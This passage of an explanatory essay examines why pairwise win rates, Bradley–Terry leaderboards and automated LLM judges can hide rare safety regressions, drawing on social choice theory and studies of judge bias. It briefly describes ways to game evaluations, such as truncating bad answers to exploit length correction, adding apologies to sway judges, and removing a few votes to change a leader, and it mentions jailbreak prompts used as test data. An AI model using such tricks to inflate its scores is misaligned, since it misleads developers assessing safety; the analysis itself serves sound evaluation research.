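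As a remedy, they ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 100% means the same order, from 81.4% to 85.4%. Correcting the original method for answer length instead raised it to 95.0%, and adding the tournament to that correction gained only 1.4 points more. A smaller tournament, which matches a new model mainly against opponents of similar strength, did almost as well. It takes about five matches to place a model among 20, while a full round-robin takes one against each.

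These gains bring the automated ranking closer to what Arena's voters like. They don't show that it detects harm any better, because the human ranking it is compared with doesn't measure harm separately.

Results with later judges vary. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that intransitivity is common and worse with weaker judges. But Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found practically no full circles when six small, recent models compared school texts and student essays.

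One plausible reason for the difference is that Brocai and Becker asked about a single quality, such as how easy a text is to understand, whereas long answers can be better in one way and worse in another. They also counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the order of the texts changed, so a possible circle could have been recorded as an inconsistent set of ties. Such sets were common, at 3.6% to 29.3% of triples.

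*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the three-release example. A language model may switch between several internally consistent rankings, and its combined choices can then run in a circle. An automated judge that sometimes puts helpfulness first and sometimes safety would behave this way, and so would a group of voters with different priorities.

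Brocai and Becker argue that intransitivity is weak evidence of how good a judge is. Gemma 3 4B was intransitive on 27% of triples of school texts, mostly because it couldn't tell close pairs apart, yet its overall ranking matched the human one about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's. Mistakes on close pairs tend to average out, and a ranking depends mostly on getting distant pairs right. That's reassuring for someone choosing among 20 very different models, but not for a developer comparing a model with its successor, because that comparison is a single close pair.

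### Giving a model more than one score

If a single score per model is too few, one fix is to use more. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.5 million Arena votes to train a language model that reads a prompt and predicts a separate Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models on that prompt. A system that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score took first place on Arena in January 2025, 25 points above the best single model.

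The method addresses a shortage of votes on narrow topics. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts concern SQL, a database language, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes needed for a stable ranking would take around a million votes in total. If conversations about suicide made up 0.05% of prompts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, collecting 3,000 votes on them would take six million votes in total. The method learns from related prompts, and it came close to its best accuracy on a topic with 100 to 250 prompts and no new votes.

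Frick and colleagues propose using it to test for regressions. A business that wants to switch models would sort its customers' prompts by topic and look at the predicted win rate for each topic. In their example, OpenAI's o1-mini did much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. A hospital could do the same with questions about drug interactions.

Prompt-dependent scores can also account for some circles. Suppose a third of prompts call mainly for helpfulness, a third for style and a third for safety. The three releases above then have a consistent order on each kind of prompt, and the circle appears only in the average. Prompt-dependent scores would show that v2 loses on the safety prompts. They can't represent a circle within a single prompt, because the method still fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each prompt.

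The method also learns only from votes. If voters on medical prompts can't tell a safe dose from a fatal one, it will accurately predict their uninformed choices. It also can't score a new version until that version has received votes.

One variant recovers some information about absolute quality from Arena's "both are bad" button. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero, and sets the probability of a "both are bad" vote at

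1/(1 + e^βA + e^βB),

where βA and βB are the two models' strengths on the prompt. Two models with a strength of 0 would get that vote a third of the time, and two with a strength of 3 about 2% of the time. This can show that both versions are doing badly on a topic, which a win rate can't. It doesn't separate dangerous answers from useless ones, since voters press the same button for both.

To represent a circle within one prompt, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each answer's single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, a and b, and the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are

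ai·bj − bi·aj.

If b is 1 for every answer, this reduces to ai − aj, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the (a, b) pairs for three answers are instead vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each about 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of circular preferences from qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, against 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. This shows that the model can represent circular preferences, but not that such preferences occur in data that wasn't built to contain them.

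Their other test used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The added flexibility helped the models predict which chat answer people prefer, but not which answer was safer. On the safety questions, the small model's score went from 85.7% to 85.5% at best, and the larger one's from 91.5% to 91.6%.

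Bakshi and colleagues found that models of this general kind barely improved predictions of unseen votes in real Arena data. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reports that dropping the transitivity assumption raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.6% for matches in the video game StarCraft II, but lowered it slightly for tennis.

Bakshi and colleagues propose a more modest correction, which keeps one score per model and adds four to six parameters for how decisive votes are between related models and how often those models tie. It roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models and hardly changed the leaderboard order. When they applied the correction unchanged to later models, they couldn't establish that it still improved the predicted odds.

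### How far a few votes can move a score

A Bradley–Terry score may barely move when a rare harm becomes twice as common, yet a handful of unusual votes can change which model ranks first. This happens because the method predicts the odds that A beats B by multiplying the odds that A beats C by the odds that C beats B, and odds grow very quickly as a probability approaches 100%.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example in which C beats B only 2% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A and B are almost evenly matched. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, the paper's formula predicts that A will beat B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%). The two cases differ by about two losses per hundred comparisons between A and C, which a 2% harm rate might cause. A developer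 who compares two strong versions through a much weaker baseline is therefore relying on rare losses that a small sample may not contain.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched real leaderboards for the votes that most affected the rankings. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the version that had been second had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Rankings from automated judges were not clearly more robust than those from people. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

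These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three chosen votes was enough to change Arena's leader, but that random changes on a similar scale barely affected the overall ranking. Changing a ranking by more than its margin of error took about 13 times as many chosen votes on average. The two GPT-4 versions were already nearly level, so swapping them is weak evidence of either one's quality, let alone its safety.

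The search could still be useful to a safety team, because it picks out votes where a strong model lost to a much weaker one. Someone can then read these votes to check whether the strong model gave a dangerous answer, as it may have. In the two votes that Huang and colleagues found, though, GPT-5.1 judged the voters' choices to be unusual, rather than the models' answers.

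## Voting theory: why a majority can prefer the more dangerous model

Suppose 100 people try both the old and new versions of a chatbot. The new version is slightly better for 99 of them, a gain of 1 unit of welfare each, but it gives the other person advice that puts them in hospital, a loss of 1,000 units. If everyone votes for the version that served them better, the new version wins 99 to 1, a lead of about 800 Elo points, while total welfare falls by 901 units.

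More votes or better judges wouldn't help here, because everybody voted and knew which version was better for them. A vote records which version a person prefers but not how strongly. The tally would be 99 to 1 whether the unlucky user lost 2 units or a million, even though the new version would have been a good update if the loss had been only 2.

### When majority rule works

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into one decision, offers a well-known defense of majority rule when there are only two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the modern version of the list:

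- The rule must work for every possible combination of votes.
- It must treat all voters equally, so that two people who swap votes leave the result unchanged (anonymity).
- It must treat both options equally, so that if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too (neutrality).
- If some voters switch to an option, that must never hurt it, and it must break a tie in that option's favor (positive responsiveness).

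A win rate is majority rule on a finer scale. In May's set-up, which Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, lays out, each voter i contributes a number Di, which is 1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for indifference. With n votes, the win rate is

W = 1/2 + (D1 + D2 + … + Dn)/(2n),

so it exceeds 50% exactly when the majority favors the new version.

The theorem therefore gives developers a good reason to trust a win rate if equal votes are appropriate. They aren't appropriate in the opening example, because the injured user can contribute only −1, and under anonymity that −1 can't have more weight than anyone else's vote.

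Majority rule maximizes total welfare when everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule that maximizes welfare weights each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose. Here that would give the new version 99 × 1 and the old one 1 × 1,000, so the old one would win. Stakes are probably similar when people compare two summaries of a news article, but they are very unequal when one answer in a thousand is dangerous, and the weights can't be inferred from the votes alone.

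An older argument for majorities treats votes as judgments about a fact. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A voter accuracy of one half is the same dividing line as a harm sensitivity of one half.

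But Condorcet's voters all judge the same question, whereas each voter in an ordinary win rate sees a different pair of answers. If one user in 10,000 receives a lethal answer, the other 9,999 never see it and can't correct that user's mistake. A developer could show the same pair to 101 people, which would help if most of them could recognize the danger, but not if they all believed the same myth about the medicine.

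### Arrow's theorem needs a third model

People often cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 as proof that voting is flawed, but it doesn't explain why a test of two versions can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it precisely. If there are more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

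- accept any combination of individual rankings;
- always produce a consistent ranking, possibly with ties;
- rank A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B;
- avoid having a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's;
- rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Pairwise majority voting can produce inconsistent group preferences. Condorcet had already found the simplest case. One voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three imaginary chatbot releases.

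With only two versions, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but it still picks the version that put someone in hospital. Arrow's theorem matters for leaderboards, which rank many models and so must violate at least one of those conditions.

### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

Distortion measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose by ignoring the intensity of preferences. It is the average welfare under the best option divided by the average welfare under the option the rule picks, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the rule never loses any welfare, and a distortion of 3 means it can pick an option with only a third of the best option's average welfare.

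Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out the distortion for votes on AI models. They assume that each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1 and votes with some randomness. A user prefers x to y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is that user's utility and β sets how reliably people vote for what is better for them. Each user has their own Bradley–Terry model, in other words, and the developer sees only the pooled votes.

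If each user votes once and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited votes. A rule called maximal lotteries, which picks at random among options with probabilities chosen so that no rival is expected to beat the mixture, achieves exactly this. The Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win on average, does worse. Its distortion is at most the square of that expression, and for large β it is at least about β. The next table shows what the formulas give.

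| β | Chance of voting for an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as voters become more reliable, because the strength of a preference shows up only in voters' mistakes. People who barely care which answer they get will vote for the worse one almost half the time, while people who care a great deal almost never will. If nobody makes mistakes, a mild preference and a strong one produce the same votes.

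A small case with β = 5 shows how this can hide a regression. Suppose the old version warns about drug interactions, which gives a utility of 1 to the 19% of users who need the warning. The new version drops the warning but is more pleasant to read, which gives a utility of 0.1 to the other 81%. Each group gets zero utility from the version it likes less. The first group votes for the old version 99.3% of the time, and the second votes for the new one 62% of the time. The new version wins 50.5% of the votes, while average utility falls from 0.19 to 0.081.

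That is close to the worst that can happen in a test of two versions at this β. Gölz and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that the winner always provides at least 1/2.53, or about 40%, of the loser's average utility. To prove their lower bound for all rules, they use a similar population with many options and choose the group sizes so that every win rate is exactly 50%. The votes then can't be used to tell which option is the valuable one.

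The 40% guarantee depends on a scale on which users often overlook small gains. In the 100-user example, if the injured user's loss of 1,000 units spans the whole range from 0 to 1, a gain of 1 unit is 0.001. If β is 5, the other 99 users can hardly tell the versions apart, and the new version narrowly loses, with 49.6% of the votes. For them to notice their small gain 99.3% of the time, β would have to be 5,000. The new version would then win 98.3% of the votes, and the lowest distortion that any rule could guarantee would be 2,500. People do notice small differences in tone, so the guarantee is very weak when the scale is wide enough to include a fatal answer.

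The theory also assumes that voters know what is good for them, and it leaves out people outside the conversation whom an answer might harm.

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena because fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes is effectively the same as using the Borda count. The top-ranked model could be about β times less useful on average than another ranked model. If the site chooses pairs in certain uneven ways, the gap has no limit, and they note that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's reweighting of votes should reduce that problem. These results describe the worst case over all imaginable populations and are not measurements of Arena's actual users.

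Distortion on real data can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person, then checked the chosen coffees against ratings they had held back. The training method that matches the best possible bound had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that used each person's group memberships, and could choose different coffees for different people, reduced it to 1.08. Knowing who is voting therefore helps, at least when the groups predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the groups don't predict this, the worst-case bound doesn't change. The experiment also provides little evidence about danger, because none of the coffees was dangerous.

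### What pooled votes leave out

The link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count can hold even when the data leave out something that affects people's votes, such as their income, their health or the instructions they were following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They proved that if every pair of options is compared equally often and there are enough votes, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count.

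The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the company trains it to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn that they could afford college.

The same thing can happen with a safety warning. Suppose users ask about the dose of a painkiller, and 20% of them take another medicine that interacts with it. The developer doesn't know which ones. The Borda score below is an answer's average share of the votes against the other two answers.

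| Answer | Value to 80% of users | Value to the 20% at risk | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, no warning | 10 | −100 | −12 | 80% |
| Dose with a warning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 60% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The answer without a warning comes first in the votes but has the lowest average value. The Borda count records only that the users at risk rank it last, so its score would be the same if its value to them were −1 instead of −100.

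The example also shows that a leaderboard can violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two answers should not depend on which other answers are in the contest. If we add three more answers that include the warning but are slightly less well written, so that everyone likes them a little less than the original warning, the original beats four of its five rivals every time and its Borda score rises to 84%. The answer without a warning stays at 80% and drops to second place, although nobody has changed their mind about the two leading answers. A model's rank can therefore depend on how many near-copies of its rivals a leaderboard includes.

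Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores follow average utility if the hidden differences between voters are independent, not too unusual, and equally large and equally spread out for every option. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions, but a rare, severe harm doesn't, because it affects one option for a few people. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons.

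They tested the idea on a public Anthropic data set in which half the comparisons reward the more helpful answer and half reward the more harmless one. They trained answer-scoring models on either half alone or on both together, without labels showing which comparisons came from which half. They then had each model score pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

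| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A model trained on both kinds of vote preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, even though half of its training data was about avoiding harm. The model trained only on harmlessness did far better on jailbreaks but was no better than chance at recognizing a helpful answer.

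The last row shows a partial remedy. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that some voters would love and others would reject gets a low score. Compared with ordinary pooling, this nearly halved the rate of harmful choices and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. The method works only if the votes include some objections to harm. Ordinary users choose whichever answer they like, so their votes may be closer to the first row than to the third.

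The percentages come from models that score answers, not finished chatbots, so they don't measure how often a chatbot would comply. They do show that a single score can hide a conflict between two goals when the votes don't record which goal each voter had in mind.

### Ratings, vetoes and separate votes

People could instead be asked how good each answer is, not just which is better. Arrow deliberately excluded such information because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those strengths can be compared between people. Grades can also avoid it, but only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor".

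Even ratings on a shared scale can miss a rare disaster, because a five-star scale, like a vote, limits how strongly one person can object. Suppose all 100 users give the old version four stars. The new version gets five stars from 99 of them and one star from the user in hospital. The average rises from 4 to 4.96, and the median, which some voting theorists prefer because it is hard to manipulate, rises from 4 to 5.

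Two other rules would catch the problem. One, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, compares options by how well off the worst-off person is under each. It would reject the new version, but also any update that made one very badly off person slightly worse off, whatever it did for everyone else. The other, the head-count rule, picks the option that leaves fewer people below a fixed line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as rather simplistic, but it requires much less information than a sum of welfare because people have to agree only on where the line is. Counting harmful answers works the same way, and it too ignores how far below the line someone falls.

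A veto lets one strong objection outweigh any number of mild preferences, but it is hard to decide who should have one. If each user has a 1% chance of objecting to an update for any reason, the chance that none of 1,000 users objects is about 1 in 23,000, so giving everyone a veto would block nearly every release. Giving a veto only to a small safety team is more practical, but it violates May's condition that all voters count equally.

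A threshold applies the veto to a measurement, so the developer doesn't have to choose which people hold it. The developer might refuse to release any version whose harm rate exceeds a fixed limit, however popular it is. If the developer keeps the old version whenever the new one fails, the rule is no longer neutral between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be justified when one option deserves to be favored for a good reason, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A known safety record seems like a similar reason to favor the old version.

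It matters that the threshold applies to harm. Requiring a larger majority, such as two thirds or even 95% of the votes, also favors the old version, but the new version in the opening example would still pass with 99%. A harm threshold requires measuring harm separately, so the developer no longer relies on the win rate to detect it.

Developers can also ask voters separate questions, such as which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Separate questions would have revealed the conflict in the Anthropic data, and they prevent better prose from offsetting dangerous advice. But a safety vote, like an overall vote, doesn't measure severity.

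Separate votes on usefulness and safety can contradict a vote on release. Suppose three reviewers agree that a version is fit for release only if it is both useful and safe. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but not useful, and the third thinks it is useful but not safe. Two of the three say that it is useful, and two say that it is safe, yet two say that it isn't fit for release. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can also happen to a panel of judges. The developer has to decide in advance whether the reviewers vote on each criterion or on the release. With three or more models, anyone who tries to merge rankings for helpfulness, safety and other criteria into a single list faces a version of Arrow's problem again, with criteria in place of voters. Developers can avoid this by publishing the rankings side by side.

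### Whether votes should measure welfare at all

A defender of win rates could reply that they were not designed to measure welfare. Arena asks people which answer they prefer and reports their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that using rankings alone is easier to justify in an election than in assessing what is best for society. An election needs a procedure that people accept as fair, and giving each person an equal vote is part of that fairness.

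Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which is also a good reason not to give strong preferences more weight. A user who desperately wants instructions for a poison may care more about the answer than any other voter does. Maximizing users' total satisfaction doesn't necessarily prevent harm, so a developer who replaced votes with perfectly measured utilities could still release a dangerous model.

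The reply is a fair defense of leaderboards, but it doesn't help a developer who treats a win rate as evidence that an update is safe. That developer is using the votes to assess the update's effects on people, and equal, unweighted preferences are hardest to justify for that use. People's preferences also don't determine whether an answer is dangerous, for example whether the dose it recommends is lethal.

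## Experiments on automated judges: length, style and safety

The calculations so far have treated the judge's harm sensitivity, q, as known, but for a real judge, researchers have to measure it. Automated judges are convenient to test because a researcher can show the same judge thousands of slightly altered answers. Most such experiments aim to measure style bias, a judge's tendency to reward length, formatting or tone independently of content, but a few also provide evidence about whether judges notice harm.

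### How the experiments work

To test an automated judge, a researcher changes one feature of an answer, keeps the content the same, and counts how many of the judge's verdicts change. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with chemicals, and the chatbot writes them. The researcher makes a copy that opens with an apology and a refusal, then gives the same ten tweets. The copy is no safer than the original, so a judge that rates it as safer must be responding to the added opening.

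The example comes from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which describes two kinds of test. In one, the judge compares the altered answer with the original, and the right verdict is always a tie. In the other, the judge compares answers from two different models, and the researchers measure how far one model's win rate moves when they add the feature to all its answers. The second test is closer to a real evaluation, where the answers differ in many ways at once.

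Such tests need two precautions. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same prompt again, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on repetition.

They also applied several of the edits to both the better and the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding would look accurate if only the worse answers were padded, but it could wrongly reject a good answer that was padded.

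### Length bias and its correction

In AlpacaEval, the set of 805 instructions described earlier, the designers randomized the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because they had found that people also favored longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model's win rate changes when it is told to give more or less detail. The baseline was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which by definition scores 50% against itself. The same model's win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer "with as much detail as possible" and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

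Their correction adds a length term to a Bradley–Terry-style regression. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

P(m beats b) = logistic[θm − θb + φ·tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψm − ψb)·γx],

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first part, θm − θb, is the usual difference in strength. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so that each further increase in length counts for less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γx, which may affect the two models differently.

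After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. With this correction, the three GPT-4 Turbo scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places.

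The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to write. The correction also made it possible to cheat by cutting bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

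Dubois and colleagues point out that other biases can be handled in the same way, by giving each one its own term. Chatbot Arena has done this with human votes since 2024, under the name "style control". Its regression includes differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold text:

log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB + β1·s1 + β2·s2 + …,

where each s is the difference between the two answers on one feature of style and each β is that feature's effect on votes. The site then ranks the models by θ alone.

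### Why correcting for style doesn't reveal harm

A style correction removes one influence on the votes and leaves the judge's attitude to harm as it was. To see what this does to q, suppose that exactly one of two otherwise equal answers is harmful, and that the log-odds of a vote against it are

h + s·d,

where h is how strongly the judge objects to harm, s is how strongly it favors length, and d is 1 if the harmful answer is the shorter one and −1 if it is the longer one. The correction sets s to zero but doesn't change h. If the judge ignores harm, h is zero too, and the corrected q is one half.

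The table shows this for a judge that ignores harm and picks the longer answer 70% of the time.

| The harmful answer is | q before correction | q after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longer one | 30% | 50% |
| The longer one half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always the shorter one | 70% | 50% |

The first row could describe a comparison between full instructions for making a poison and a brief refusal. The correction stops the judge from preferring the harmful answer, but doesn't make the judge reject it. In the second row, length is unrelated to harm and q doesn't change.

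The third row shows a case where correcting for length can hide a safety regression. If a new version of a chatbot drops its warnings about drug interactions, its answers become shorter, and a judge that favors longer answers will tend to vote against them. That verdict is correct, but it is based on length rather than safety, so the correction removes it.

Correcting for length helps little if the judge already penalizes harmful answers. If a judge would reject the harmful answer 60% of the time at equal length, random differences in length lower that to about 58%, so a perfect correction raises q by about two percentage points. Even then, the developer in the running example would need 196 million comparisons. Raising q substantially requires a different judge or different instructions for the same judge.

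### How much safety counts in an overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, told an automated judge to compare answers on five criteria, including safety, before giving an overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 mostly technical questions on which the judge compares each model with an older GPT-4. Under the safety criterion, a model was supposed to respond only to the safe parts of a request if a full answer might break the law or hurt someone.

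They then checked how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. These are averages over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.727 doesn't mean that safety had much influence on the verdicts, because models that write better answers in general may also get better marks for safety. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few technical questions raise a safety issue. The figure for style may be misleading too, since a judge might form a general impression first and then rate style to match.

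Feuer and colleagues also analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to see which ratings varied together. The factors common to all five criteria explained at least 87% of the variation in correctness, completeness and style, but only 4% of the variation in safety. A separate safety rating therefore contains information that the other ratings don't, and an overall verdict that follows the other ratings will lose most of it.

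Their editing experiment gives more direct evidence about what affects a verdict. They altered the best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one statement. But dangerous advice is often a single error, such as one wrong dose in a page of sound information. A judge with these priorities would probably prefer a friendly answer with the wrong dose to a rude answer with the right one.

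The same paper introduced SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known correct answers. Feuer and colleagues took one small model and applied five methods of preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They compared each resulting model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto with its safety score.

| Preference training | Win rate | Safety score |
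|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6% | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5% | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6% | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8% | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7% | 48.5 |

ORPO raised the win rate by seven points and lowered the safety score by nearly five, far more than the margin of error of about 0.3. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have called that an improvement. (The paper's tables disagree on two figures. Another one gives a win rate of 9.2% with no preference training and a safety score of 48.5 for DPO. ORPO's win rate goes up and its safety score goes down either way.)

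Preference training didn't always make models less safe. After DPO, the win rate of a model trained on a different set of conversations, Magpie, rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. A third model, Tulu, scored higher on safety, at 50.6, with a win rate of only 4.3%. Win rates were poor predictors of both whether safety rose or fell and how safe a model was.

About 45% of the safety questions come from one test of social bias, so a lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean more answers that could injure someone. All the trained models were also small by current standards.

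### Judges asked only about safety

An overall verdict might neglect safety because it also depends on other qualities. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ruled out this explanation by asking judges only which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe. Specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit material, toxic language, misinformation and self-harm. Five models answered the prompts, producing 2,303 pairs of answers, and human annotators also decided which answer in each pair was safer.

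The table's second column gives the net win rate of an answer with an added apology over the same answer without one, where 0 is even and 100% means the answer with the apology always wins. The next three columns show how many percentage points each feature moved a model's win rate against another model. For position, a positive number means the judge favored the first answer.

| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Position, two models | Added length, two models | Agreement with humans |
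|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 | −4 | −1 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 | −15 | −1 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 12 | −23 | −1 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 | −29 | −1 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 | 18 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 | 4 | 0 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 | −16 | 0 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 5 | −1 | −2 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 | −12 | −1 | 68% |
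| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 | 13 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 | 0 | −1 | 62% |

When two answers differed only in the apology, the one with the apology had a net win rate of up to 98%, according to the paper. Real refusals often begin with an apology, so judges may have learned to treat one as a sign of safety. The effect was smaller when the answers came from different models, but the apology still moved win rates by 10 to 15 points for five of the eleven judges.

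Under the formula for rare harm, a perfect judge would raise a model's win rate by 15 percentage points only if the model's harm rate fell by 30. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, adding an apology to the start of every answer also raised the win rate by 15 points on average, without making any answer safer. This could mislead developers, because successive versions of a chatbot often differ in how much they apologize.

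Position had an even larger effect, moving win rates by up to 29 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant corrected for it by averaging both orders when they tested the other features. Averaging can't remove the effect of an apology, because the apology stays with the same answer in both orders.

The last column comes closest to measuring q, the judges' harm sensitivity. If q equaled the agreement rates of 62% to 71%, the developer in the running example would need roughly 45 to 136 million comparisons. This estimate is rough because the annotators could also call a tie and some pairs contained two harmful answers or none. A judge asked which answer is better overall might well be less sensitive to harm.

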